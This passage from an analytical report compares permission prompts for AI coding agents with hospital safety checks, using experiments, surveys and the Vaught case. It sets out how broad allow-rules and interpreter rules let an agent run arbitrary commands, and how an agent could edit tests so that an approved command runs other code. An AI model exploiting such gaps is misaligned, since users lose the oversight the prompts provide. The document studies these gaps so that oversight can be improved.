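The two results may be compatible. Ancker's clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year. If they had become used to reminders in general, a new one would have started at a low acceptance rate rather than falling to one. Ancker's team accepts that heavy exposure may have hidden this effect. Embi and Leonard's result is also ambiguous, because a doctor who has considered the same trial several times and found no suitable patients may stop responding but still read the alerts. Habituation probably does affect how clinicians respond to alerts, but the hospital evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

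### When the danger is rare

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Searchers who rarely found anything gave up on each image sooner, which was sensible for the many images without a tool but made them miss more of the tools that were there.

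Unlike habituation, the low-prevalence effect doesn't need the same message to repeat. Every image in the experiment was different. The effect also suggests that if AI agents improve and propose fewer dangerous actions, users may be less likely to notice each one, because it will come after a longer run of harmless actions. The total number of accidents could still fall, since there would be fewer dangerous actions to miss. But finding a tool in a picture is a different task from working out what a command will do, so the 7% and 30% figures can't be carried over to permission prompts.

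### Warnings and routine questions

A drug alert is a warning that appears because the software has matched an order with a rule about harm. A permission prompt normally appears because the action belongs to a broad class, such as running a command or editing a file, and most actions in that class are harmless. A user who approves 97% of prompts may therefore have disregarded no warnings, whereas a prescriber who overrides 80% of alerts has disregarded many, some of them correct.

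Even when prescribers override an alert without reading it, they have still used their judgement in choosing the drug, much as a nurse who skips a scan still uses theirs. The prescriber can also order a blood test and stop the drug later, which is why "will monitor" is often a good reason to override. Monitoring can't help after an agent's command has permanently deleted something.

### The swapped prompt

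The most direct evidence about permission prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the experimenters ran a seeded test by replacing the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

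The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. With a sample that large, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the swapped prompt early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

The early refusal rate of 17% matters more than the later drop to 5%, although the drop looks like habituation. Even near the start, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If everyone had refused at the early rate, the testers would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved the other 874. Most of the problem was therefore present before the session could tire anyone out. Perhaps these professional testers had brought the habit of approving from earlier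 work.

The drop may not be entirely due to the prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. Anthropic doesn't state whether the experimenters chose the moment of the swap at random. If they didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts could include more fast clickers, because someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts. Random timing would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since slow readers might never reach a fiftieth prompt.

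Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. A reviewer who refused 3% of prompts at random would catch about 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers caught 13.6% overall, so at least some of them were telling dangerous commands from safe ones. After 50 prompts, they caught 5%, which is barely better than the random reviewer. The comparison is rough, because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

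The experiment also can't show why the testers approved. Every dangerous command reached the gate, so the 13.6% combines the other three factors in the formula for what a gate stops, which are examination, recognition and refusal. One tester may have clicked without looking, another may have read the command without understanding it, and a third may have understood it but decided that a throwaway test machine wasn't worth protecting. The third counts as a failure in the results but might behave quite differently at work.

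The lack of personal stakes is probably the most serious limitation. The testers had no files of their own to lose and were presumably keen to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners answer permission requests, reports that 82.2% of survey respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This suggests that real users would catch more than 13.6%. Other features of the experiment suggest they would catch less. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real one can look as innocent as `cargo build`.

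Each person was tested only once, so we can't tell whether about one tester in seven was careful and would have caught nearly every dangerous command, or everyone was careful about one time in seven. An employer choosing people to supervise agents would want to know which, and only repeated tests of the same people could answer that.

Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. It published the results in its announcement that automated review would become the default on several plans, and a poor human score supports that decision. An independent replication would therefore be useful, with commands and an environment that Anthropic didn't choose. Salerno and colleagues cite some independent support, an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the overreach. The evidence makes it hard to argue that people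 catch most dangerous requests at a prompt, but it doesn't establish that the catch rate in ordinary work is 13.6%.

### Why an approval rate doesn't measure vigilance

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, it was reporting 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate.

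Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous request and approves every safe one, approves 99.9% of requests. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, and both are higher than the real users' rate.

Real users also refuse safe requests, for instance because the agent has picked a clumsy approach or because they have changed their minds. The approval rate therefore depends on three things:

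approval rate = 1 − (danger share × catch rate + safe share × refusal rate for safe requests)

The table shows four invented reviewers who each answer 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Invented reviewer | Safe requests refused | Dangerous requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fussy and vigilant | 2,897 | 100 | 97.0% |
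| Fussy and blind to danger | 2,897 | 0 | 97.1% |

The last two reviewers both match Anthropic's 97% approval rate, although one stops every dangerous action and the other stops none. Nearly all the requests they refuse are safe, so the approval rate mostly measures how often they refuse safe requests.

The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. If about one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the approval rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point even if users went from rejecting every dangerous request to approving every one. The other 3.9 points would have to come from something else, such as better agents making fewer requests that users object to, or a change in which users still answer prompts.

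An approval rate shows that users are missing dangerous requests only if those requests outnumber refusals. If 10% of requests were dangerous and users approved 97% of all requests, they could be catching at most 30% of the dangerous ones, because they would refuse only three requests for every ten dangerous ones. The catch rate can't be higher than the refusal rate divided by the share of requests that are dangerous. With a refusal rate of 3%, users could be catching every dangerous request as long as no more than 3% of requests are dangerous. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of requests that are dangerous in ordinary use.

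Anthropic's better argument for inattention is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do say no when they have something to judge. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the gap between 39% and 3% could also mean that they find more to disagree with in plans.

### What developers report about their own reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked at one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

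A third also reported becoming less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another kept reading and approving each request by hand, and found it exhausting. Interviewees also mentioned deadlines, but familiarity was the main reason they gave for taking less care.

Most respondents (76.6%) check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more comfortable granting read-only access. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it would have stopped the deletion of the server branches if the user had noticed the word "delete". It fails when a dangerous action looks routine, because someone who skims for alarming words will approve `python3 setup.py`.

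*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes similar ways of saving effort among 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The paper concludes that developers aim for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". For example, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. On this view, users often skim because they have decided their time is better spent elsewhere, and telling them to pay more attention won't change their reasons.

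Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and that prolonged reliance on the agent erodes the knowledge and judgement needed to supervise it. If so, a user could read every prompt and still get worse at recognising danger. However, this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from essay writing, chatbots and older kinds of automation. The swapped-prompt experiment covered only single sessions, so it can't show whether users get worse over months.

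The survey probably understates how careless people become. A third of respondents admitted to becoming less careful, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. Someone who clicks "allow" without noticing won't remember it, and few professionals like to describe themselves as careless. Respondents may have overstated their understanding too, since 73% claimed to understand fully what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described partial understanding or none. The researchers also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with an unusual interest in permissions.

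The 47.7% who say they read carefully and the 13.6% catch rate come from studies of different people, and a careful reader can still misunderstand a command, so the gap doesn't prove that the 47.7% are fooling themselves. Still, users are probably less vigilant than they report. One developer, who complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", sometimes uses a mode that bypasses the prompts altogether.

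## Standing permissions that remove the gate

A user who approves a command without reading it might still read the next prompt carefully, but a standing permission stops that prompt from appearing. In the formula for what a gate stops, careless approval lowers examination, while a standing permission lowers reach.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, a common command for running a project's tests. Besides yes and no, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for any command that begins with `npm test`. That choice saves a rule in a settings file that applies to every later session in the same repository. By contrast, permission to edit files, when granted at a prompt, ends with the session.

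Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, 150 of them for tests, and refuses three of the other 50. The approval rate is 98.5%. After one click on "don't ask again" for tests, the developer answers only 50 prompts and still refuses three, so the approval rate falls to 94%. The developer now looks more vigilant, although 150 commands a day run without a prompt. Those commands break no rule, and a manager searching the record for carelessly approved prompts won't find them. Teams can also share settings through version control, so one developer's rule can remove a prompt for colleagues who never chose to remove it.

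### Shared logins and open sessions

A hospital login checks a user's identity only at the start of a session, so anyone who takes over an open session can access records or release drugs without passing the check.

Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, drew on interviews and observations with hundreds of medical workers. They found a unit's shared password taped to the device it protected, and door codes written on the doors of emergency supply rooms so that clinicians who forgot the code could still get in. One software vendor gave staff stickers to write their username and password on and attach to the monitor.

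Hospitals use automatic time-outs to close sessions that clinicians leave open, but clinicians defeat the time-outs too. At one hospital, they put styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected whether anyone was at the computer. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. Some clinicians left a session open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. One physician, whose dictation system timed out after five minutes and took a minute to reopen, estimated that logging in used up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. But physicians have also ordered drugs for the wrong patient because an open session still showed somebody else's record.

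That study gives no rates. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, surveyed 299 medical staff and students, of whom 220 (73.6%) had at some point received a colleague's login. All 45 residents had, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. Among interns, 83% said they had needed the system for their work but had no account, compared with 10% of nurses. Medical students in Israel, where the researchers work, can change departments every week, and registration is slow. Much of this sharing therefore began because people lacked accounts rather than because they were impatient with logging in.

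The 73.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for clinicians in general. The researchers recruited through colleagues and Facebook groups, and only 300 of about 2,500 people who saw the survey started it. The survey also covered respondents' whole careers, so someone who borrowed a login once as a student counts the same as someone who borrows one every day. In a 2021 interview study, *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. The survey may have drawn franker answers because it was anonymous and, in particular, because it asked about receiving a login rather than giving one away.

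*Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* reports that 49 of 52 operating-room nurses agreed that nurses in their unit took drugs from the cabinet every day while someone else was logged in. In intensive care, 14 of 29 agreed. Almost all the nurses in both units said they recorded at least nine out of ten removals, so the record could be nearly complete and still name the wrong nurse.

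Silencing an alarm is a milder version of the same decision. Some nurses in the earlier barcode study switched off the audible alarm, which silenced every later alert, but they could still see the alerts if they looked at the screen.

### Overrides at the drug cabinet

An automated dispensing cabinet is a locked, computerised cabinet that stores drugs on a hospital ward. The nurse normally selects a patient and takes a drug from that patient's list of pharmacist-reviewed orders. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the review, because in an emergency the patient may not be able to wait. Each override is a separate decision, but the hospital lists in advance the drugs that an override can release. That list works as a standing permission for everyone who uses the cabinet.

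Nurses also use overrides when nothing is urgent. A 2025 review, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, says many studies have explored this problem and traces it to queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions, and confusion about when hospitals permit an override.

### The RaDonda Vaught case

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old recovering from a brain bleed, was due for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed (midazolam). The order reached the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

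RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping across the unit and training a colleague, went to the cabinet to fetch Versed. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* (2022), Vaught typed "VE" without realising that the search required the generic name. When Versed didn't appear, she used the override, which unlocked a much larger set of drugs, and typed "VE" again. The cabinet then showed vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

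The cabinet showed a notice that the drug was not in Murphey's profile and a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders. Vaught continued and took the vial at 2:59 pm. She later told federal inspectors that she had been talking to the trainee, had picked the first drug on the list, and had not checked the name on the vial again. She gave the injection in the radiology department, which did not yet have barcode scanning, and left Murphey unmonitored. Staff called the emergency team at 3:29 pm. Murphey died the next day.

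Vaught testified to the state nursing board that a new records system had caused long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to avoid the delays. "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day," she said, even for a bag of fluids. At Vaught's trial, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution agreed that all the hospital's nurses faced delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. The hospital's medication safety officer also testified to technical problems with the cabinets, according to a case summary from the Florida Board of Governors Self-Insurance Programs (2022). At the time of the trial, Vanderbilt had neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

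If this testimony is right, nurses had often seen the red box when nothing was wrong, so it gave them little reason to stop. Vaught could also readily explain the missing sedative as another delay.

Officials faulted the hospital as well as the nurse. The hospital's written policy required a pharmacist to review a high-risk drug before a nurse removed it, unless waiting would harm the patient. Federal inspectors quote this policy in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) and criticise the hospital for giving no guidance on how to monitor patients after such drugs. They concluded that the hospital's failures had put patients in immediate jeopardy. According to KFF Health News, a state investigator testified that Tennessee's health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". But the department took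 no action against the hospital, while Vaught lost her nursing licence. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of gross neglect and negligent homicide.

Prosecutors presented the override as reckless, and the defence blamed the hospital's systems. The override made the wrong drug available, but some later checks remained. The vial's cap carried a warning that it held a paralysing agent, and vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed needs no mixing. Routine overriding may explain why Vaught ignored the warning on the screen, but not why she missed the one on the vial.

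After Murphey's death, the hospital took vecuronium off the override list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because emergency teams may need it immediately. Removing the override entirely would have protected patients from one kind of mistake but exposed them to dangerous delays.

Unlike an agent's standing permission, a cabinet override covers one withdrawal and records the drug and the time, which helped the inspectors reconstruct what happened. The nurse also still chooses the drug, whereas an agent with its approval prompts turned off chooses its own actions.

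### Settings that stop an agent from asking

Claude Code users can save a rule from an approval prompt, write allow rules in a settings file, or start a session in bypass mode. Anthropic states that deny rules still apply in bypass mode and a few actions still need approval, although users can turn off even the prompt for dangerous deletions.

An agent in bypass mode can also have broader permissions than its settings suggest. Developers who start agents from their own code can use a list called `allowed_tools` to approve tools in advance, but the list doesn't block other tools. Anthropic warns that if a developer lists only "Read" and turns on bypass mode, that mode approves everything else, including editing files and running commands.

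Some permissions are hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had let Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, the app offered no way to take the access back. New sessions began without it, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them from the app's history. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were to use the computer's own access controls, where available, or to uninstall the app. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Whether a tired user can switch off a gate therefore depends partly on the product.

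Engineers are open about why they want to remove the approval gate. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, describes keeping lists of approved commands by hand as tedious. Anthropic published these interviews to promote its automated reviewer, so it had reason to pick customers who disliked prompts. Still, Zhong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from public complaints. They also found that repeated requests to run a failed command outside a sandbox led some users to disable the sandbox.

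### Why a narrow rule can allow almost anything

An allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs, matches the text of a command, not its effect. In Claude Code, the tool that runs these commands is called "Bash", and an asterisk in a rule stands for any text. The rule `Bash(git log *)` allows only commands that display a project's history. The shorter rule `Bash(git *)` allows every command in Git, the program that manages the project's versions, including the one that deletes branches on the server. Even `Bash(git * main)`, which requires the command to end in "main", lets the agent insert an option that makes Git run another program of the agent's choice.

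Rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in a particular language, are broader still. `Bash(python:*)` names a single program, but Python code can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs. An agent with this rule can therefore delete files even if the user has blocked `rm`, the usual command for deleting them. Anthropic gives a similar warning about `devbox run`, which runs other commands inside a prepared environment. A rule that allows `devbox run` followed by any command also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder.

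Even the rule for `npm test` is less specific than it looks, because the command runs whatever the project's configuration defines as its tests. If the agent can edit that configuration or the tests themselves, it can change what code the approved command runs.

Users may accept a standing permission while thinking about a much smaller job. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Codex asked to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt included an option not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly. A user who chose that option to get one word changed could have given the agent permission to change other files later.

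Claude Code closes some of these gaps. It checks each part of a chained command, so a rule allowing `npm test` doesn't cover a deletion added after it. It still requires approval for `find`, normally a search command, if the agent adds an instruction to delete the results. But these checks run before a command starts, so they can't limit what an approved interpreter does once it is running.

### How many users have turned prompts off

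Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to the company, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that were nearly equivalent.

It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, they add up to 48%, so almost everyone who had written a rule had given the agent nearly unlimited access to the shell. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had done so. Even 24% is a large share for a setting that removes most of the protection.

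Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure counts someone who once permanently approved `npm test` the same as someone who works in bypass mode all day. The share of interactive sessions that began in bypass mode, 25%, is more informative, although some of these sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate.

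All these figures predate August, when the automated reviewer became the default on several plans. With the reviewer on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but the rules stay in the settings file and take effect again if the user switches to another mode.

Damage can follow when users remove prompts. Of the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 (28%) involved automatic approval. In another report, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could clean up duplicate files. The protection had also covered other files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

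The collection shows that automatic approval contributes to real losses, but public reports can't show how much more often losses happen without prompts. The similarity between the 28% of reports and the 25% of sessions isn't evidence that automatic approval adds almost no risk, since the reports cover 13 products and only 97 concern Claude Code. People who knowingly accepted the risk may also be less likely to complain in public, and others may not mention their settings.

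### Adding up the losses

If a quarter of 1,000 dangerous actions run in sessions without prompts, the other 750 reach a user. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, users would stop 102 of those, or about 10% of the original 1,000, and 898 would run.

The quarter in this calculation is the share of sessions that start in bypass mode, so the calculation assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, which may not be true. Users may choose bypass mode for long, unattended jobs, which contain more actions and probably more dangerous ones. Or they may use it mostly inside containers, where fewer actions can do serious damage. The calculation also leaves out allow-rules in the remaining sessions, which would lower the total further.

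The table shows how the share of dangerous actions stopped depends on both factors. The 50% and 90% catch rates are invented for comparison.

| Dangerous actions that run without a prompt | Stopped at a 13.6% catch rate | Stopped at a 50% catch rate | Stopped at a 90% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 50% | 90% |
| A quarter | 10.2% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| Half | 6.8% | 25% | 45% |

At the lowest catch rate, a company that banned bypass mode would stop at most another 3.4% of dangerous actions, and fewer if the extra prompts made its developers less careful. At a 90% catch rate, the ban would stop another 22.5%. Standing permissions therefore do the most damage where the prompts work well, so a company that improves its prompts has more to gain from finding out who has turned them off.

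## Time pressure and workload

If time pressure leads nurses to skip scans and developers to approve commands unread, these workarounds should become more common whenever there is more work per person, whoever is on duty. A manager may instead blame carelessness or poor training. Careless staff would skip checks on quiet shifts as well as busy ones, and if poor training were the cause, the workarounds would occur mainly among newcomers.

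### Workarounds on busy wards

Van der Veen and colleagues' 2020 analysis of the Dutch barcode study covered 5,793 drug administrations by 272 nurses. Of the factors they examined, staffing had the strongest association with workarounds. Nurses used workarounds in 45% of administrations on wards with at most five patients per nurse, and in 85% on wards with six or more.

The table gives their adjusted odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

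| Factor | Compared with | Odds ratio for a workaround | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 | 2.90 to 10.83 |
| Evening round (6 to 10 pm) | Morning round (6 to 10 am) | 3.60 | 2.11 to 6.14 |
| Afternoon round (2 to 6 pm) | Morning round | 1.60 | 1.05 to 2.45 |
| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 | 1.51 to 4.44 |
| Saturday | Sunday | 2.24 | 1.31 to 3.84 |
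| Wednesday | Sunday | 1.92 | 1.20 to 3.07 |
| Drug from a rarely used class | Digestive and metabolic drugs | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.11 |
| Drug not taken by mouth | Drug taken by mouth | 1.28 | 1.05 to 1.57 |
| Nurse with at least two years' experience | Less experience | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.76 |
| Three or more drugs for the patient | One drug | 0.96 | 0.66 to 1.41 |

The result for experience is weak evidence against poor training as the main cause. The researchers only compared nurses with more and less than two years' experience, most nurses had more, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect. Years on the job also aren't the same as training on the scanner. Carelessness doesn't explain the results well either, because the difference between well-staffed and badly staffed shifts remains large after the model accounts for some nurses using more workarounds than others.

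Workload doesn't easily explain some of the results. Patients with three or more drugs take longer to serve than patients with one, but their doses were no more likely to involve a workaround. Perhaps the number of patients matters more because each one means another wristband to find. Saturday isn't obviously a busy day. The higher odds for drugs not taken by mouth probably have more to do with barcodes than with time pressure. For example, van der Veen and colleagues point out that a vial of infusion powder may have a barcode while the bag the nurse mixes from it does not.

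Like the study's link between workarounds and errors, the adjusted ratio of 5.61 may partly reflect other factors. The ratio was 12.21 before adjustment, so recorded factors such as the time of day explained much of the original difference, and unrecorded ones could explain more. The hospital itself is the most worrying factor. The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used different barcode software. If the hospital with seven patients per nurse also had the scanning system that was hardest to use, the system's effect would look like an effect of staffing. The model allows for differences between wards, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this confusion. Evening rounds differ from morning ones in other ways, since more patients are asleep and nurses may not want to wake them.

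A smaller British study, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020), raises a different doubt. It compared two similar surgical wards in one hospital, only one of which scanned barcodes. Drug rounds appeared to take no longer on the ward with scanners, and each dose may have taken less time, though two wards are too few to settle the matter. If scanning adds no time, it's hard to see why busy nurses would skip it. The average probably hides the slow cases. A scan that works takes seconds, but a missing wristband or dead battery can take minutes, and a nurse with seven patients has fewer minutes to spare than a nurse with four.

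Pressure probably causes workarounds, given how strongly they are associated with staffing, but it is unknown how much of the 5.61 is due to pressure. Van der Veen and colleagues say only that workload may be an important cause, and they call for trials of ways to reduce it, such as having pharmacy technicians give out the drugs.

### Why managers don't hear about the obstacle

A hospital could fix a bad label or a shortage of scanners if somebody reported it, but *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) found that nurses rarely report what goes wrong. The study drew on 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which were picked for their reputation for excellent nursing. Of the 194 failures counted, 28 were errors and 166 were what the paper calls problems, where something the nurse needed was missing or something else got in the way.

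For 93% of the problems, nurses got what they needed to continue and did nothing further. Only 7% of their responses drew attention to the cause, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted simply telling the department responsible.

In one case, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, so that colleagues would have some too. The patients got clean beds, but the other unit now had less linen, and the suppliers had no way of knowing that they had sent too little.

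These nurses were neither careless nor badly trained. All had worked on their unit for more than three years. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late, unpaid, to finish their work, by an average of 45 minutes. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that Tucker found the most experienced nurses especially good at getting past obstacles. Experience may therefore make the problem harder to see, because a skilled nurse's quick fix causes less disruption for others to notice.

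Nurses had several reasons not to report these failures. They were already losing about 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to them, and reporting would take more time away from patients. Most of the nurses interviewed thought their manager expected them to cope alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence. Solving a problem unaided was also satisfying. One nurse said colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

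When a nurse works around an obstacle, the work continues and the manager sees a ward that functions. But the cause remains, so the obstacle comes back. Tucker and Edmondson call this an "illusory equilibrium" because the ward looks stable while the repeated fixes wear out the staff.

They studied everyday supplies and information rather than barcode checks, but the same thing could easily happen at an approval gate. A nurse whose scanner can't read a label still gives the drug on time, and the pharmacy keeps printing the same labels. The override logs from the American barcode study would not have helped much, because most entries recorded only that the barcode wouldn't scan.

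With AI agents, unlike in hospitals, the company that makes the agent can collect usage data without waiting for a complaint. This is how Anthropic knows how many users have turned prompts off. But the data don't show why users did so, and their employers may not have the data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

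The other difference is that a developer's fix can be permanent. The nurse who borrowed linen may run out again next week and eventually complain, but a developer who adds an allow-rule never sees that prompt again, so they have even less reason to tell anyone it was useless.

### Who pays for a check, and when

Checking costs time, and the person who checks pays that cost immediately and every time. The harm that the check might prevent is rare, comes later, and often falls on somebody else. The benefit of one careful check, measured in time saved, is roughly:

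benefit = chance that the request is dangerous × chance that checking leads to a refusal × loss avoided

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reading leads the reviewer to refuse half of the dangerous ones, and a dangerous action that runs takes the company 100 hours to repair. A careful reading then saves the company an average of 0.05 hours, or three minutes. If the reading takes 30 seconds, it saves six times as much time as it takes.

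Now suppose that the user who clicked "allow" does only five of those 100 hours of work, and colleagues do the rest. Each check then takes the user 30 seconds of reading and saves them an average of nine seconds, so skipping it saves the user time but is bad for the company. These numbers are invented, and nobody does this calculation at a prompt. But users learn the same thing from experience, because when they skip a check they nearly always save the time and see nothing go wrong.

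Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn on automatic approval and knowingly accept the risk, because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session.

A nurse who spends five minutes finding a working scanner takes those minutes from other patients, so skipping the check is not necessarily selfish. Skipping it can also harm the nurse, as RaDonda Vaught's conviction shows. But such a rare penalty, however severe, probably does little to change the behaviour of a nurse who has used the override hundreds of times without trouble.

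Developers sometimes have a stronger incentive than nurses to check what they approve, because an agent that deletes files on a developer's own laptop hurts the person who approved the deletion. The incentive is weaker when the agent can reach shared servers or customers' data, because the harm can fall on other people. Even so, 46% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey worried that others would hold them responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

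### Deadlines and agent approvals

Some developers say that deadlines make them check less. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." This developer would let the agent generate the code, then test it and ship it if it worked. Testing may catch broken code, but it won't reveal that the agent read a private key or deleted something elsewhere. Another interviewee often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something."

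In the survey that followed the interviews, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined the three causes, so the figure can't show how many did so because of time alone.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that someone who approves the same kind of request 20 times may have been in a hurry each time. If a product that learns from past decisions treated those approvals as a preference and stopped asking, it would make the effect of a brief period of time pressure permanent.

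Wu and colleagues' survey offers some evidence against the rival explanations. In it, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who are careful with code can still approve actions without close review, which is hard to attribute to a careless character.

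Developers often approve agents' actions without close review even when they know the risks. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts, in ways the adjustment didn't fully capture. Still, the result suggests that telling developers about the dangers probably wouldn't be enough.

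This survey offers weaker direct evidence for pressure. Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to find approval requests and other interruptions more demanding, and to feel more pressure to keep up with others. These correlations were small, at about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has approved a lot of half-understood code may find every later request harder to judge. Wu and colleagues leave it to others to test whether developers review less closely as the number of requests in a session grows.

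An experiment could settle much of this by giving some users a tight deadline and others plenty of time, then showing both groups the same dangerous request. No published experiment on agent approvals appears to have done so. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied only which actions triggered a prompt, ran automatically or were blocked. Participants had no deadline, and the instructions asked them to answer carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of how to run such agents, discusses time pressure but relies on an experiment in computational pathology. The claim that deadlines weaken approval gates on agents is plausible and agrees with the hospital evidence, but it rests on self-reports, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

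### A model of limited attention

If reviewers get worse as requests pile up, a gate that requires approval for every action may catch less than one that requires it selectively. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) works out when this would happen.

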